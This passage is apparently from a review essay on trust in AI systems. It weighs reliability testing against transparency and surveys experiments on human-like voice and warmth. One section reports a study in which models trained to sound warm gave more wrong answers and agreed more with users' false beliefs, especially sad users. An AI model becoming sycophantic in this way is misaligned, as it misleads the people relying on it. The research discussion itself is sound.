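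Computational reliabilism, Durán and Formanek's view that a program's reliability justifies belief in its output, takes the second position. Durán and Pozzi describe three kinds of evidence for reliability: technical evidence such as error rates and validation tests, whether the system draws on accepted scientific knowledge, and whether its results survive trials and criticism by other scientists. For example, an AI system from BenevolentAI proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug increased herpes infections in some patients, and the team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them. This debate improved the recommendation without anyone explaining the system's internal workings.

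In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) argues that being able to see inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. To decide whether to trust a model, Shen says, we need to predict whether it will keep its contract. Someone who can run the model on any data can measure that directly, without looking inside. Seeing inside without running the model is usually not enough, since even programmers who can read every line of a complex program still test it. In medicine, similarly, regulators want clinical trials of a drug as well as a theory of why it should work, and doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. People with a new pacemaker check their pulse at first and gradually stop.

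This is a strong argument about what is possible in principle, but it depends mostly on the assumption that people can run a model on "any data they like". A hospital can't run a model on next year's patients, and Shen concedes that testing can take enormous effort and requires a clear definition of what the model must do. Schuster and Boge add that nobody knows how to tell when there have been enough tests, or when the tests have been varied enough. Reliabilism also allows a system to miss a patient's cancer and still count as reliable, and Durán and Pozzi ask whether doctors may keep relying on it after such a failure. They also worry that a few available indicators may be given too much weight when others are missing.

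The newsgroup program is the strongest example in favor of looking inside a model. It really did score 94%, and a reliabilist with no other evidence would have trusted it. The highlighted word "Posting" showed within minutes that the score would not carry over to other texts. Shen accepts this use of explanations and describes a model that recognizes chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it. Anyone who learns this can tell, without collecting more pictures, that the model will fail when there is no spoon. A sensible explanation is much weaker evidence that a model will succeed, because the explanation may be incomplete and the model may have other faults.

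Defenders of transparency face a problem that Durán and Pozzi call transparency regress. If we trust a model because a second program explains it, we need a reason to trust the second program. A third program that explained the second would need the same justification. Ribeiro and colleagues stopped the regress by testing LIME on models whose workings they already knew. That is a reasonable place to stop, but trust in the explanation then rests on LIME's track record.

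The two sides therefore disagree less about accuracy than they seem to. Explanations help developers and auditors decide what to test, and tests show whether their suspicions were right. For example, testing on the web pages confirmed the suspicion raised by the word "Posting". But a user who sees one answer at a time can rarely run such a test.

The case for transparency is stronger when people care about the reason for a decision, not just its accuracy. Durán and Pozzi discuss a network that reportedly distinguished criminals from other people by their faces with about 95% accuracy. A judge who sentenced someone because of the curve of their mouth would violate that person's rights however accurate the network was. American law likewise requires lenders who refuse someone credit to identify the main factors behind the credit score, even if the score's error rate is low.

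Durán and Pozzi also describe a program that classed a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains. An analysis of which inputs had most influenced the result pointed to his marital status, relationship and education, not his ethnicity or country of origin. He could use that information to contest the result. If the analysis was wrong, though, he would spend his appeal arguing about factors that had made no difference.

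## Human-like voice and warmth as causes of trust

A name or a pleasant voice can't make a system more deserving of trust the way robustness, introspection, adaptivity and transparency can when they work. A car that has a name and a voice drives exactly as well as the same car without them, so if people trust it more, the cause must be something other than its driving.

The usual explanation is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics, above all a mind that can think and feel, to something that isn't human. Waytz, Heafner and Epley, in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), propose that anthropomorphism raises trust in two steps. A human-like cue first leads people to attribute a mind to the machine, and they then apply what they have learned about other people, including that someone who notices things and plans ahead usually does a job better than someone who acts mindlessly.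 Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes the first step as automatic. People know humans better than anything else, so a voice or a pair of eyes is enough to bring that knowledge to mind.

When people judge each other, they can reasonably treat thoughtfulness as a sign of competence, because a thoughtful doctor probably is a better doctor. But a machine's voice is a separate part that a designer can attach to a good system or a bad one.

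### Iris and the driving simulator

Waytz and colleagues tested the idea on 100 people in a driving simulator, years before chatbots became popular. One group drove an ordinary car. A second had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. A third had the same automated car, but it was named Iris, and recordings of its female voice delivered nearly the same script.

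Participants rated the car after the first course. On the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a practically unavoidable crash. Waytz and colleagues measured the change in heart rate, had students rate from videos how startled each participant looked, and counted staying calm as a behavioural sign of trust.

| Measure | Iris compared with the unnamed automated car |
|---|---|
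| Mind attributed to the car | 0.65 standard deviations higher |
| Calmness in the crash | 0.68 higher |
| Trust stated in the questionnaire | No significant difference |
| Overall trust (questionnaire and calmness combined) | 0.48 higher |
| Blame for the crash | 0.44 lower |

The result depends heavily on calmness, which is an odd measure of trust because a familiar voice might soothe people without making them think the car drives well. The two groups also differed in whether a person or the car had been talking to them. The lower blame was fair here, since the other driver caused the crash, but the experiment can't show whether people would also excuse Iris for causing one.

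Epley says in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that a grant from General Motors supported the research, and that carmakers wanted to know whether people would hand over control to the car. The voice seems to have made people more willing to do so. But both automated cars drove equally well, so any trust the voice added was unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

### Trust that falls more slowly

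A human-like manner might also change how people respond to a system's mistakes. In three experiments reported in *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers declined less, especially when participants were more uncertain. The difference largely disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust as a person would.

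Slower loss of trust could be an advantage for a system that people abandon too quickly, such as the statistical model in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. But in de Visser and colleagues' experiments the advice was getting worse, so trust that fell more slowly was less sensitive to trustworthiness.

The effect may not be dependable. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, repeated the experiment with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. A human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer gave them advice, and the advisers' accuracy fell in stages from 100% to 0%. The decline in trust varied by adviser, but there was little evidence that trust was resilient for any of them. The review *Humanizing Machines* (2025) describes the opposite effect, in which human-like language raises expectations so much that a single failure makes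 people angrier and less satisfied.

### What human-like manner does in a chatbot

Chatbots can sound human without a recorded voice or an avatar. According to *Humanizing Machines*, the word "I" and emotional language make a model's output seem more credible and less risky. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight combinations of name, photograph and writing style, and writing style mattered most. A human name and photograph made little difference when the assistant wrote like a machine. But the differences between the eight combinations explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human-like people found the assistant.

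A chatbot that seems more human doesn't necessarily earn more trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday topics. The most human-like version had a name, wrote informally, varied its response speed and showed warmth and empathy. The least human-like version was quick, neutral and factual. All participants knew they were talking to a language model.

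People rated the first version 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale and exchanged more messages with it (d = 0.25). But they entrusted almost the same amount to both versions in a game with real rewards (d = 0.002). The study was large enough that an average effect of even 0.2 standard deviations is unlikely. The effect may differ between countries, since Brazilians reported more trust in some human-like versions and Japanese participants reported less in one of them, but each version had only about 100 users per country.

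Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust failed to rise because the human-like version seemed no more competent or intelligent. This fits a distinction between attributing intelligence to a machine, such as the ability to remember and plan, and attributing experience to it, such as the ability to feel fear or pleasure. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT on both. Participants also compared the populations of pairs of countries, saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's and could then change their own. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, while those who attributed more experience to it took its advice slightly less often.

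A warm manner suggests feelings more than intelligence, so it may be a poor way to get people to follow factual advice. However, the study found only correlations, and emotional capacities might matter more when someone asks about a relationship.

Relying on a chatbot only when it seems competent is reassuring only if people judge its competence correctly. In Colombatto and colleagues' study, the advice presented as ChatGPT's actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it. Participants who received better advice did not rate ChatGPT as more intelligent or accept its advice significantly more often. They had little chance to notice that the advice was better, because nobody told them the right answers.

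### Praise, emojis and a flood barrier

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested warmth with a much newer model, GPT-5.4. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a flood barrier. Participants decided again after talking to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated those risks.

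The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone. The warm version praised the user's questions and added emojis. The contextualized version explained the arguments with analogies from the user's work, studies or hobbies. Some participants got both changes and some got neither.

The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts most. Warmth and contextualization each weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade.

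The final decisions hardly differed between versions of the assistant. With each version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it. People who rated the assistant as more competent were more likely to move away from the experts' recommendation (a standardized coefficient of 0.21, where 0 means no relationship). Emotional trust, such as feeling comfortable relying on the assistant, didn't predict the decision. People gave their ratings after deciding, so some may have called the assistant competent because they had just followed it.

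The results don't rule out effects of warmth in other settings. Participants already found the neutral assistant fairly warm, and they faced no consequences for choosing badly. The question also had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone relied on the assistant appropriately.

### The same tutor under two labels

Another way to isolate the effect of an apparent mind is to change only what people believe about the speaker. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 computer science students two text-based lessons in explaining short programs. They told the students that one tutor was human and the other was an AI, but the same person taught both lessons.

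Students felt somewhat more connected to the "human" tutor, with a median score of 19 out of 24 compared with 16. They felt equally competent after both lessons. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with 27 students the study could have missed sizeable effects.

In the interviews, eleven students doubted that an AI could really care about them or connect with them, which suggests that the label affected how caring the teacher seemed. But students excused mistakes just as readily under both labels. One forgave the "human" because people make mistakes, while another had expected the "AI" to forget things. This small study therefore gives no sign that students are more forgiving of an apparently human teacher, though it measured their experiences and not whether they followed wrong advice.

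### When warmth changes the answers

Training a model to be warm can change its competence, which was held fixed in the discussion so far while only the presentation varied. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the results: two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-4o.

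| Type of question | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 percentage points |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points, rising to 11 when users stated a wrong belief and 11.9 when they said they were sad. Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the example of coughing to prevent a heart attack. Most models identify this as a hoax, but a warm one might describe it as an interesting response.

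To test whether warmth caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also gave shorter replies, but this explained little of the difference. One possible reason for the errors is that people often soften hard truths to be kind, so the writing that models learn from may link warmth with avoiding disagreement.

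Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem. The results show that one common way of making a model warm can make it less accurate, but they don't show that every warm model must be less accurate. The models date from 2024, instructing models to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects, and a developer could reward accuracy and warmth together.

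### Ease of use or unwarranted trust

The best argument for a human-like manner is that people can't benefit from a good system they refuse to use. If a driverless car drives more safely than its owner, a voice that persuades the owner to let the car drive may prevent a crash. A conversational style might also make it easier for people to ask what a system's answer means or to challenge it.

Some evidence suggests that people are more at ease with human-like systems. People sent more messages to Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' human-like chatbot, and 76% of the participants in an earlier part of that study wanted future systems to be more human-like. But the chats were about food, and a longer chat doesn't show that people are more willing to question an answer. Vu and colleagues found that believing the tutor was human made some students anxious about making mistakes or asking too many questions,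 so they found it harder to question an apparent person than a machine.

Critics worry that a human-like manner makes people trust a system beyond its abilities. The driving simulator study supports this worry, but the newer chatbot experiments found little or no increase in trust or reliance. Those experiments used text and low-stakes tasks, so they are weak evidence about spoken voices or users in distress. Training a model to be warm can also do harm without raising trust. If the model's wrong answers rise from 12 in 100 to 19 and its users trust it as much as before, they will accept more errors.

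A fair test would ask whether the cue helps users tell right outputs from wrong ones:

discrimination = share of right answers followed − share of wrong answers followed

Like many explanations, a friendly voice could lead users to follow a larger share of both right and wrong answers without widening the gap between the two shares. The gap could widen if the assistant sounded hesitant mainly when it was likely to be wrong, because that hesitation, though also a human-like cue, would carry information about the answer.

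The closest existing evidence comes from an experiment that made a model seem less human. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In two studies, with 470 and 604 participants, the companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models. In the second study, the machine video made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. Inconsistent answers aren't always wrong, but such caution could help people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

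Adding a car that drives badly would make Waytz and colleagues' experiment a direct test of whether the voice, Iris, improves passengers' judgment. Half the passengers in each car would hear Iris, and all of them could take the wheel. If those who heard Iris took over from the good car less often than those who didn't, but from the bad car just as quickly, the voice would have improved their judgment. If they were also slower to take over from the bad car, it might only have made them more willing to leave the driving to the car.
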